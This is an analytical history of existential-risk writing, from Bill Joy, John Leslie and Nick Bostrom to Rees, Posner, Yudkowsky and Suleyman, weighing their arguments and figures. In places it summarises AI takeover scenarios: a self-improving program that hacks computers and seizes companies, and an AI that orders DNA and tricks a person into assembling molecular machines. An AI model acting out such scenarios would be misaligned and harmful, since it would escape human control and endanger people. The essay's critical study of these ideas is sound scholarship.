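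More's argument about disarming the responsible therefore depends on what a technology gives its owner. A country that declines to develop better computers falls behind in medicine, industry and war, but one that declines to make mirror bacteria loses no defence, because having its own would not protect it from anyone else's. Relinquishment has a reasonable chance with technologies like mirror bacteria, particularly if few laboratories could do the work and everyone can recognise what they have agreed not to build. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 were asking for this kind of relinquishment, which Kurzweil would have called fine-grained.

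Joy's intelligent robots are an example of the second kind. He described such dangers as building up through "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances". Each advance is useful to whoever makes it. A government that wanted to stop in time would have to decide which advance to forbid, then persuade its rivals to forbid it too.

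## How did the warnings become an academic category?

Bill Joy grouped robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines together because all three might copy themselves. Philosophers were meanwhile compiling a longer list of dangers, based on whether humanity could recover from them. John Leslie published such a list as a book in 1996. In 2002 Nick Bostrom named these dangers "existential risks", defined the term and ranked them, and universities later founded research centres to study them.

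### Leslie's list and the doomsday argument

Routledge advertised Leslie's *The End of the World* as the first comprehensive survey of its subject, although Beard and Torres mention an earlier one, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), by the novelist Isaac Asimov. The Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced Leslie's full list of dangers in his review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). The list begins with familiar dangers such as nuclear war, pollution and disease, then covers asteroids, nanotechnology, computers and the creation of a new big bang in a laboratory. Leslie also included people's unwillingness to bring up children, and philosophical views, such as Schopenhauer's pessimism, that might make extinction seem no great loss.

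In *The end is nigh*, an essay that appeared just before the book, Leslie (1996) thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries away. He was more worried about ordinary computers, which already helped to control nuclear weapons. He had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, which he called a "guesstimate", and then raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument. In the book he put humanity's chance of survival at perhaps 70 per cent. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) said only that the chance of survival might well be good.

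Bracewell complained that after discussing the separate risks so carefully, Leslie had simply reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the risks because a total cannot exceed 100 per cent. But actuaries avoid that problem by multiplying the chances of surviving each danger. Five independent dangers of 10 per cent each leave a 59 per cent chance of surviving them all, so the combined risk is 41 per cent, not the 50 per cent obtained by adding them. Leslie could easily have done the calculation, though it would have turned guesses into a total that looked more exact than it was.

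The doomsday argument came from the cosmologist Brandon Carter. By Leslie's figures, about one in ten of all humans ever born is alive today. If humanity died out soon, people living now would have a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it spread through the galaxy, they would belong to a tiny early minority, perhaps one human in ten thousand or far fewer. Leslie argued that people should be reluctant to think themselves so exceptional and therefore raise their estimate of the risk of early extinction.

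Bayes's rule shows how much the argument raises the estimated risk of early extinction. A 5 per cent risk means odds of 1 to 19. On the figures above, a randomly chosen human is a thousand times more likely to be alive now if extinction comes early, so the rule multiplies the odds by a thousand and the risk becomes about 98 per cent. Leslie's own estimate was far lower. He thought the argument was weaker if the future is not yet determined, because there would then be no fixed number of humans against which to judge whether anyone was born early. Critics reply more simply that a history with a thousand times as many people also gives any particular person a thousand times as many chances to be born, which exactly cancels the effect.

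The doomsday argument had followers and critics on the internet. Bostrom (1996) examined it in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* the year Leslie's book came out. Crocker (1998) sent the Extropians an analysis, *Once more with the Doomsday Argument*, and challenged them to refute it. By 2002 Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but did not apply to humanity's actual situation. He recommended Leslie's chapters on the separate dangers, but did not rely on the argument that had raised Leslie's estimate from 5 per cent to 40. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen also rejects the doomsday argument in *Doomsday rings twice*, though he defends a related argument that is just as gloomy.

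### Definition, grid and classes

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat that could either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do permanent and drastic damage to what it might become. He arrived at it by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether those people can recover:

| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
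| One person | a stolen car | death |
| A group or region | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Everyone | moderate global warming | existential risk |

"Terminal" includes injuries so severe that the victims can never live the sort of life they hoped for, such as permanent enslavement.

Bostrom counted the first atomic test as the first existential risk that people created, although physicists now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. By his definition, a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out a disaster on the evidence they have. This is reasonable, since nobody can act on evidence they lack, but it means that some strange possibilities count as risks. Bostrom had argued that our world might be a computer simulation, and he thought that until this argument was refuted, it would be dishonest to leave out the danger of somebody switching the simulation off.

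Bostrom gave several reasons for treating existential risks separately. Preventing them benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. People also have no experience of such disasters and may not fear them enough. Most importantly, humanity cannot deal with them by trial and error, because nobody would survive to learn from a mistake. This last argument is convincing about the final disaster but less so about the technology that might cause it, since people can learn from smaller disasters. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. An engineered germ that killed a thousand people would similarly teach survivors a great deal, provided it came before a worse one.

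He then sorted existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is a fairly sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman, his word for beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. This might happen if civilisation collapsed and could not rebuild because it had already used up the easily mined coal and metal.

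In a shriek, posthumans arrive but realise only a narrow part of what was possible. In Bostrom's example, a person's mind copied into a computer improves itself, takes power and arranges the world to suit its own preferences. Whimpers take longer. Minds that spent nothing on play or other "hobbies" might gradually outcompete those that did, until hardly anything people now value was left. He thought perhaps only a singleton, or single world power, could prevent this.

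### The ranking and where it came from

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, more to start a discussion than to make firm claims. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He followed these with an engineered disease, accidental gray goo, something unforeseen, a physics experiment, a natural disease, an asteroid and runaway global warming.

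"Existential Risks" put nanotechnology first because its author, Nick Bostrom, expected a destructive replicator to be much easier to build than a defence against it. He combined Eric Drexler's ideas of replicators and active shields with Mark Gubrud's argument about arms races, and cited both men. His example of a dangerous superintelligence, a machine that consumes the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, to which he referred readers.

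Bostrom's two nanotechnology scenarios owed much to people outside universities. He cited eight works for them. Three are books, two by Drexler and one by Thomas Schelling, *The Strategy of Conflict*, which is about bargaining and threats. Four are online or movement publications: Robert Freitas's paper on replicators eating the biosphere, Gubrud's paper for a Foresight Institute conference, and two of the institute's own documents. The only journal paper, by Ralph Merkle and others, is a theoretical study of a molecular tool for removing hydrogen atoms.

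The superintelligence entry also cites eight works. Three are books, two by Hans Moravec and one by Ray Kurzweil. Four come from a magazine, the web or the movement: Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, an article by Moravec in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, the Extropians' debate about Vinge, and Yudkowsky's work. The eighth is Bostrom's own journal paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

Neither of those two journal papers is mainly about the danger. The entry on physics experiments, by contrast, cites three physics papers, two from specialist journals and one from *Nature*, although Bostrom ranked that risk eighth. He may still have been right to fear nanotechnology and AI more, since academics had written very little about either danger, and physicists who studied the danger from physics experiments had mostly been reassuring. But a sceptical reader of the 2002 paper had few independent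 results to check its ranking against.

Bostrom did not cite I. J. Good on superintelligence, or in his passage on the copied mind, where he described a version of Good's intelligence explosion. He may have taken the idea from Vinge, who had quoted Good at length. Bostrom also appealed to John von Neumann's authority, repeating a report that von Neumann thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. His source was an essay published in 1979, twenty-two years after von Neumann's death.

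Bostrom presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. He thanked Freitas, Gubrud, Leslie and Robin Hanson for comments, and Joy for discussions, so he had help from several of the people whose arguments he was assessing. The paper was published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which until recently had been the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists shared the Extropians' aim of overcoming human biological limits, and Bostrom had helped found their international association.

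Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30 per cent in Leslie's book, because Leslie was estimating extinction within five centuries, whereas Bostrom set no time limit and included disasters that leave people alive. Bostrom called his figure a subjective opinion. It rested partly on indirect evidence, such as Hanson's argument about a "Great Filter". Because astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, Hanson reasoned, at least one step between a lifeless planet and the colonisation of space must be extremely unlikely, and that step may still be ahead of us. Bostrom thought this gave only subtle hints about the danger, but that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news.

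### Changing the order of inventions

Like von Neumann, Bostrom doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could last. He added that the effect of an imperfect ban depends on what it is meant to prevent. A few factories that keep making ozone-destroying chemicals do limited harm, but a single escaped replicator might destroy everything.

Bostrom proposed that governments and researchers should influence the order in which technologies arrive, speeding up those that protect people, such as vaccines and sensors, and slowing down those that threaten them. He called this "differential technological development". It offers a middle course between Joy's relinquishment and Max More's call to speed up, but it requires knowing which technologies are protective. Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed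 every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, much as Good had in 1965, because it could help people deal with other dangers. To use invented figures, suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would halve the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. But if the delay let programmers halve the danger from superintelligence, the chance would be 72 per cent in either order. The case for haste therefore depends on how much researchers could learn by waiting, which Bostrom did not estimate.

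He thought that if a country insisted on developing molecular assemblers without adequate controls, and persuasion failed, other states would have a duty to stop it by force, perhaps compensating its people afterwards. Yudkowsky now proposes something similar for data centres. The danger in both proposals is that governments might attack one another, each claiming to be preventing the end of the world.

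Bostrom summed up his ethics in a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing whatever has the best worst case. Since some disasters are beyond anyone's control, the worst case is always extinction, and under maximin everyone should simply enjoy the time left. Maxipok ranks an 81 per cent chance of a poor but safe world above an 80 per cent chance of a rich and happy one, which is a good reason to treat it as a rule of thumb, as Bostrom did.

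### What the category changed

Leslie had already put nuclear war and gray goo in the same book. Bostrom's category gave people a reason to compare them, since the same effort or money might reduce one risk more than another. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018), a Cambridge thesis, describes Bostrom as starting with extinction and looking for anything that might cause it, whereas earlier authors started with a particular problem, such as pesticides or the bomb, and mentioned extinction as the worst that could happen.

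Beard and Torres point out a drawback of the comparison. Listing dangers by cause works well only if each disaster has one main cause, or a few that researchers can trace and interrupt. For example, a war that wrecks hospitals during an epidemic belongs under two entries, and estimating them separately may miss their combined effect.

The harm in this category also included the loss of humanity's future. The astronomer Carl Sagan had calculated in 1983 that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion births, assuming humanity would otherwise last another ten million years at its existing size, with lives of a hundred years. Bostrom's estimates were much larger, because he imagined people colonising other galaxies and minds running on computers. Beard and Torres trace his approach to a form of utilitarianism that counts every additional happy life as a gain, which explains why numbers matter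 so much in it. They also trace it to transhumanism, which explains why merely surviving is not enough.

Joy and Bostrom could share nearly all the same fears and still classify the remedy differently. Joy saw giving up a dangerous technology as a way to escape catastrophe, while Bostrom considered a permanent end to technological development a catastrophe in itself. He listed rule by an anti-technological religious or ecological movement among the crunches. He also wrote that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, which is true by definition if failing to develop it is such a disaster. This reasoning doesn't apply to a temporary halt or a ban on a single weapon.

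The name helped researchers organise. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Hecker lists many successors, including a centre at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped start both. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, but by then other universities were using his term.

### Objections to the definition

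In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom defined existential risk so narrowly that no atrocity in history qualifies. He classed genocide as a local risk and wrote that world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Schuster and Woods answer that people who commit genocide want to permanently change what humanity can be, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the kind of collapse others dread.

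Bostrom's grid sorts disasters by how many people are in danger and whether they can recover, not by how much those people matter. He said explicitly that an endurable disaster need not be acceptable, and he classed genocide as terminal for its victims. A murderous regime that permanently ruled the whole world would also meet his definition. His remark that such disasters were ripples, which had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness, is harder to defend. This is difficult to believe of the Second World War unless the total includes an enormous future that may never happen.

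Schuster and Woods also doubt that scholars had neglected existential risk. Bostrom had joked that scholars wrote more about dung flies than about existential risks, and he later made a similar point about dung beetles by counting papers in a database. When Schuster and Woods searched the same database in March 2020, they found 100 papers on "human extinction", 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. Bostrom was right that few people were studying how everyone might die, since historians of genocide don't usually study that. The subject looks less neglected if it includes mass killing.

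Their most difficult objection concerns the word "okay". In Bostrom's terms, a peaceful, healthy humanity that could never become posthuman would have suffered an existential disaster, although most people would be glad to leave such a world to their grandchildren. His best reply is that the disaster is the permanent loss of an option that later generations might want, even if we do not. This is a good reason to keep the option open, but not a good reason to treat losing it as comparable to everybody's death.

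Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, had the opposite complaint. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had helped found, he called this view of risk "un-transhumanist" because it treats risk as a threat and ignores the opportunities. Fuller's model was the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who planned for life after an atomic war. Fuller argued that preparing for the worst can produce useful inventions even if the worst never comes, and that a disaster would probably leave many survivors who could build something new.

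That is a sensible attitude to disasters with survivors, but Bostrom's category is for disasters that leave none. Fuller also accused him of tying humanity to the body of *Homo sapiens*. This is wrong about the 2002 definition, which refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and so allows for people who have become machines. Fuller is more persuasive when he observes that people come to want the world they expect to get. If our descendants were content with a future that we would call a whimper, somebody would have to decide whose judgement counted. Bostrom did not say whose should, although his definition depends on what is desirable.

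Hecker's broader criticism is that the category turns the future into a "technological optimisation problem". If the worst loss is of what technology could make possible, then technology becomes the standard for judging human life, and politics becomes a means of reaching that future safely. Hecker adds that researchers in the field thought they were nearly alone partly because they had not read Hannah Arendt, Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders, who wrote after the Second World War about modern technology and human survival.

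The criticism applies mainly to Bostrom's reasons for the category, not to every use of it. A person can want to prevent extinction without caring about other galaxies or enhanced minds. Hecker cites work by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler and the economist Partha Dasgupta as showing that extinction would be worse than any other outcome even for people who reject utilitarianism. Nobody has found comparable agreement that remaining human would be a catastrophe.

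## How did books carry the arguments onward?

General readers could already buy a book about the Singularity when Nick Bostrom ranked the existential risks in 2002. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, published *The Spike* in 1997 and a revised American edition in 2001. Broderick (2012) called it the first book-length consideration of the subject. A book could reach people who would never have joined a mailing list, but unlike the list's members, its readers could not reply.

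### A mailing list becomes a book

Broderick took his central idea from Vernor Vinge and acknowledged this on his opening page, which the bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces. The page quotes two sentences from the abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper, which predict superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era. Broderick then replaces Vinge's term with "the Spike", because he thought the event would look like a spike on a graph. In December 1996, about halfway through writing the book, he had told the Extropians that his word was shorter and easier for people who were not physicists or mathematicians.

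The novelist Norman Spinrad reviewed the 2001 edition, and Broderick (2001) forwarded an extract to the list in *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*. Spinrad wrote that the central idea came from Vinge "with generous acknowledgment". He also credited Vinge, apparently wrongly, with coining "the Spike".

The new name made an old confusion worse. Broderick correctly explains that an exponential curve takes as long to rise from one to two as from 1,000 to 2,000. But he then says the curve goes "straight up" some time between 2030 and 2100, which an exponential curve never does. *Books : reviews* (2001) supplies the missing step by explaining that the line becomes vertical because machines cleverer than people would make development faster still. This is I. J. Good's argument, and a graph of past progress is not evidence for it.

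*Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) also reports a talk in San Diego in February 1995, in which Vinge said that technologies usually advance by "a superposition of saturating curves", with a new one taking over as the last levels off. Ray Kurzweil's website published the excerpt in July 2001, and he based *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on the same chain of S-curves. Kurzweil may not have taken the idea from Vinge, since he had announced his law of accelerating returns in 1999 and technology forecasters had been drawing such curves since the 1960s.

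In *SPIKE*, an email to the Extropians, Broderick (1997) reproduced the index of his book's first edition, which gives a rough measure of what he used. Eric Drexler appears on about 70 pages, Vinge on about half as many and Good on one. That page, 127, is also the only one listed for John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam and "ultra intelligence". Vinge's essay quotes both Good and Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, so Broderick may well have found all three there. Drexler's share shows how much of the forecast still depended on nanotechnology in 1997. Broderick also renamed nanotechnology "minting", from the initials of molecular nanotechnology.

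Much of the rest of the book came from the mailing list. One member, Dan Clemmensen, told a newcomer in October 1997 that Broderick had turned the list's discussion of the previous year into the core of the book, making it far more coherent and adding material on Drexler and Hans Moravec. The book quotes many members at length. Two of them, Lyle Burkhead and John Clark, appear as "Augustine" and "Pelagius", after the theologians who quarrelled over free will.

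Clemmensen himself contributed the wildest scenario. At two in the morning, a student at MIT uses a decision-support program to improve the program itself. He uses the improved version on his operating system and then on his hacking program, and takes over the computers in his dormitory. By six he is running on the whole web, and by the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Clemmensen had predicted in May 1996 that something like this would happen within ten years.

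He added that it was illogical for anybody to agree with him, because if progress is exponential or faster, most of the necessary change comes in the final year and nobody can see the event coming a decade ahead. Broderick called the date preposterous but found this reasoning persuasive. The drawback is that ten quiet years would not count against the forecast. Robin Hanson objected that computers had been joining the internet for years without any takeoff, and Broderick replied that the critical number of connections might still arrive, "perhaps tomorrow".

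For contrast, Broderick described a 1996 US Air Force study that imagined six versions of the year 2025. The most technological version had powerful computers, global databases and virtual entertainment, with little order and much anxiety. He thought it timid, but it has proved more accurate than Clemmensen's student.

Broderick also tried to test the trend in computing, using the record for the largest known prime number. The record went from 909,525 digits in January 1998 to more than two million in June 1999, which he compared to doubling the size of the number every eleven seconds. The arithmetic is right, but the size of the number is a poor measure of computing progress, because adding one digit makes a number about ten times as large and gives the computer hardly any more work. Some of the gain also came from volunteers who lent their machines to the search, not from faster chips.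 Even so, he passed on an estimate that there was a nearly 80 per cent chance of finding a three-million-digit prime by November 2001, and the search found one with more than four million digits that month.

### "Help... I've been popularized"

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of Broderick's sources for *The Spike*, and he reviewed the book for the list. In Yudkowsky (1997), *Review of "The Spike"*, he called it a fine book, "Wrong, of course", and accepted that nobody could say in six pages what he had said in forty. But he objected that Broderick had kept his dramatic conclusions and left out the technical paragraphs that led to them. Without the sentences before them, a few of Yudkowsky's sentences about society made him sound like a socialist.

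Yudkowsky thought he now understood why books such as *Engines of Creation* explain a technology carefully and then repeat the explanation just before the exciting part. He reasoned that Drexler must have known people would quote only the conclusion, so he packed the reasoning into it. Yudkowsky concluded that authors have to write for their "readers' readers". The history of gray goo supports him, since COMPUTE! had repeated Drexler's billions of replicators but left out the bottle of chemicals they were floating in.

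Even people who cared about quoting accurately could get it wrong. In June 2001 Broderick complained that a magazine reviewer had attributed invented words to him. He added that "wow" appeared in his book only in a quotation from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky objected within a day that he had written "gosh-wow", and had used it sarcastically about pictures of the future that he deplored.

The publisher simplified the arguments further. Broderick had rated the Singularity and near-term nanotechnology five out of ten each for "bogosity", on a scale where cold fusion scored about nine and the flat earth ten. On its page advertising the American edition of *The Spike*, Macmillan instead promises that "we'll all become effectively immortal". It mentions social dislocation on the way to a "dazzlingly transcendent future", but not extinction.

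### The Astronomer Royal's odds

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made warnings about these dangers more respectable with a book published in 2003. He had called it *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher dropped the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, Rees said the book grew out of years of talks to students and others about scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment. The atomic scientists had shared these concerns, and Rees extended their tradition to include the newer fears.

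The physicist Robert Park reviewed Rees's book in *End of the world?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and described its main subjects as engineered germs, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers. This is nearly Bill Joy's list, and Rees did cite Joy. According to a hostile review on Fourmilab, Rees labelled people by whether he agreed with them, calling Kurzweil a "guru" and Freeman Dyson a "futurist", but Joy the inventor of the Java computer language. James Gosling led the design of Java, so this label slightly overstated Joy's credentials.

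Rees put the odds that "our present civilization on Earth" would survive the century at no better than fifty-fifty. If the risk is constant, that is about 0.7 per cent a year. His estimate includes a collapse of civilisation that leaves billions of people alive. John Leslie's figure was for extinction, so comparing the two makes Rees seem far more pessimistic than he was.

Rees accepted that the chance of gray goo was remote and that the self-replicating machines it requires might be impossible. But he compared the problem to Pascal's wager, since even a tiny probability has to be multiplied by the number of people on earth. With six billion people, one chance in a million comes to 6,000 expected deaths, and one in a billion to six. Park thought the chance was zero. He wrote that bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they stop when the local food runs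 out. This is a good argument against a replicator with a bacterium's limits. Rees's calculation shows only that the expected number of deaths depends on a probability nobody has measured.

Rees made a more useful contribution by asking who was entitled to accept, on everybody's behalf, even a very small risk of destroying the earth. The question arose because some physicists had worried that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might do so. Park considered Rees's question the most important issue in the book, but warned that caution has risks too. Only advanced science could deflect an asteroid, and if HIV had appeared ten years earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients had AIDS.

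Rees also bet a thousand dollars that by 2020 a single case of bioterrorism or biological error would have killed a million people. Covid-19 had killed more than that by the end of 2020, but nobody has established whether it began with a laboratory accident.

### A judge does the sums

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal judge who wrote widely on law and economics, tried to work out how much to spend on such risks. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) describes how Posner sorted disasters into natural ones, scientific accidents, side effects of useful activity and deliberate attacks. Posner selected one risk of each kind: asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism.

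He discussed omnivorous nanomachines and superintelligent machines, but set them aside because they would need decades of scientific advance. His idea of the danger from superintelligent machines drew a good deal on films. Mises Daily, in a libertarian attack on the book, quotes his suggestion that robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", as in *The Matrix*. According to Parson, the book describes that film in affectionate detail.

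It was odd for Posner to keep the largest asteroids, which strike once every 50 to 100 million years, and drop superintelligent machines, which might be a few decades away. He could have answered that astronomers know how often asteroids strike and can look for the next one. Parson reports that adding up the risk from impacts of every size gives 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year, almost all of them from the largest and rarest. Nobody could do such a calculation for a superintelligent machine. Posner's method therefore favoured dangers that scientists had already measured, even though unmeasured dangers could be just as large.

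The accelerator shows what happens when the probability is uncertain. In the feared accident, colliding nuclei produce a particle of "strange" matter, which converts the nuclei it touches until the whole earth has become a sphere about 100 metres across. Like the burning atmosphere and gray goo, it is a chain reaction that nobody could stop. Two groups of physicists worked out upper limits on the chance, partly from the fact that cosmic rays have been hitting the moon for billions of years without destroying it. Posner valued the human race at 600 trillion dollars, or about 100,000 dollars a person. Multiplying his value by the physicists' limits gives the most that the risk could cost each year:

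| Upper limit on the yearly chance | Who calculated it | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Brookhaven, alternative case | $12 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven, main case | $1.2 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven, alternative case | $1,200 |

From top to bottom, the table's results range from a risk so costly that the collider should never have opened to one with a negligible expected cost. Changing the value of a life by a factor of ten affects the result far less than the physicists' assumptions do. Parson agreed with Posner that all four dangers deserved more attention, but thought this conclusion rested on separate arguments about each one, not on the general method. He called the framework thin and unevenly applied.

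Posner's price also covers roughly the people now alive. An economist who included future generations, as Bostrom did, would get a much larger figure and would have to decide how much to discount the lives of people born a thousand years from now.

### Good's explosion as a nuclear pile

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, brought together the astronomer Rees, the judge Posner and writers from the mailing list. Bostrom edited it with Milan Ćirković, also an astronomer. Rees wrote the foreword, Posner wrote a chapter on public policy, and Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author, helped write the one on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI presented the arguments from his emails and web essays to academic readers.

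Yudkowsky credited Good with the idea of the intelligence explosion but did not repeat his own earlier calculation, which came to four years. He instead used an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if it causes more than one. Fermi's team let the average rise to 1.0006.

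Suppose each improvement a machine makes to itself leads to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, one initial improvement produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + ... = 1/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 0.9, the total is 10 improvements. When it is 0.99, the total is 100, and at 1 or above there is no limit. A small change in *k* near 1 therefore changes the total greatly, and years of slow progress while *k* is below 1 would not guarantee slow progress afterwards.

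The comparison is better than the four-year sum because it includes the possibility of no explosion. But Fermi could measure his neutrons and had control rods ready to stop the reaction. No one had measured *k* for a machine, and it might fall as the easy improvements ran out.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky used nanotechnology for a new purpose, to show how a machine with only an internet connection could affect the physical world. In his example, the machine works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to companies that make the molecules to order. It then pays or tricks somebody into mixing the products in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a simple molecular machine, which builds better ones. Drexler had recommended this route through proteins to engineers in 1986, but in Yudkowsky's example the machine takes the engineers' place.

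Yudkowsky's scenario replaced a replicator that escaped by accident with a machine that had another use for the material. "You are made out of atoms which it can use for something else," he wrote, a shorter version of his 2001 story about the Riemann hypothesis. Part of the example came true in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold became able to predict the shapes of most natural proteins accurately. Molecular factories did not follow, so the later steps evidently required more than knowing how proteins fold.

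### Opinions in place of curves

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to its largest audience yet. According to Fisher and Severini, it was a *New York Times* bestseller, and Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel all endorsed it. Bostrom quoted Good near the beginning, which he had not done in 2002. He also retold Yudkowsky's story of the mail-order proteins in a text box and credited it to him.

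Bostrom improved on Good's argument by naming its missing step "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve a machine's intelligence. He proposed that the machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by recalcitrance. If the machine does all the work, the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant (d*I*/d*t* = *kI*) and linear if recalcitrance is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², the hyperbolic equation under which Heinz von Foerster's projected population becomes infinite. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level, but the formula is equally compatible with high recalcitrance.

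Bostrom also used a different method to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. Vinge and Kurzweil had extended the trend in computer hardware, but Bostrom rejected their reasoning and relied on surveys he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller. They asked four groups when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups were attendees of conferences on the theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI society, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Bostrom concluded that human-level machines were fairly likely by the middle of the century and that superintelligence might follow soon afterwards.

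Fisher and Severini argue that the surveys hid the older assumptions without removing them. People who believe in general AI are more likely to answer questions about it, and only 31 per cent of those invited replied. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. If the Singularitarians had influenced many of these people, Vinge's and Kurzweil's curves would have come back into the book as expert opinion, with what Fisher and Severini call "an air of scientific credibility".

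Müller and Bostrom had acknowledged the selection problem themselves. Bostrom also wrote that the respondents put too little probability on late dates, so he did not simply adopt their answers. Fisher and Severini show how the older ideas could have reached the respondents, but not that they did reach them. Nobody had asked the respondents what they had read. An expert may have had much better reasons than Kurzweil's for giving a similar date.

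The most-cited authors provide a partial check, since they were chosen for their citations and not for attending a conference. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050, ten years later than the median among people at the meetings on general AI. Fisher and Severini would expect a difference in this direction, but it is not large, and only 29 of the hundred replied.

A later survey suggests that the wording of the questions mattered more than the choice of respondents. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two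 answers should be much closer than 69 years, and recruiting respondents more carefully cannot fix that inconsistency.

The danger described in *Superintelligence* does not depend on 2040 or any other date. Most of the book is about what a superintelligent machine might do and how hard it would be to give it the right goals. The date mattered to readers deciding whether to worry now, and Bostrom offered them a record of people's expectations in place of a record of chip performance.

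### The wave

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, returned to the exponential curves in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. He dismissed arguments about the Singularity as a distraction but was sure that exponential progress would continue. Fisher and Severini find that he sometimes attributes this growth to the nature of technology and sometimes to customer demand, falling costs or the ambitions of company heads. They conclude that he turned technology into a "Promethean monolith" whose course is fated.

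Their criticism is fair to Suleyman's title, since people can't stop a wave from arriving. It is less fair to his explanations, because demand, cost and rivalry are ordinary forces that can all push in the same direction. But these forces can also weaken, so he is not justified in using the word "inevitable".

Suleyman focused on AI and synthetic biology, two of Joy's three technologies, and nanotechnology was no longer a main concern. He shared Joy's fear that a single person might soon be able to kill on the scale of an army, and could point to DNA-making machines that a private buyer could afford. But he proposed a different remedy, "containment", a mixture of technical safeguards, audits, licences and treaties that would keep the new technologies under control while companies went on developing them.

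### Everyone dies

By 2025, Yudkowsky had learned to write so that his readers could pass the argument on to others. He and Nate Soares, the president of the institute he had founded, put their whole conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They gave no date, which left out the kind of prediction that had failed most often in the older literature. They argued that some things about the future are easier to predict than others, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

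Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument was also newer than Good's. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compared this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. Wiener had worried about a machine that does exactly what it was told, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argued that nobody can reliably tell a machine what to do.

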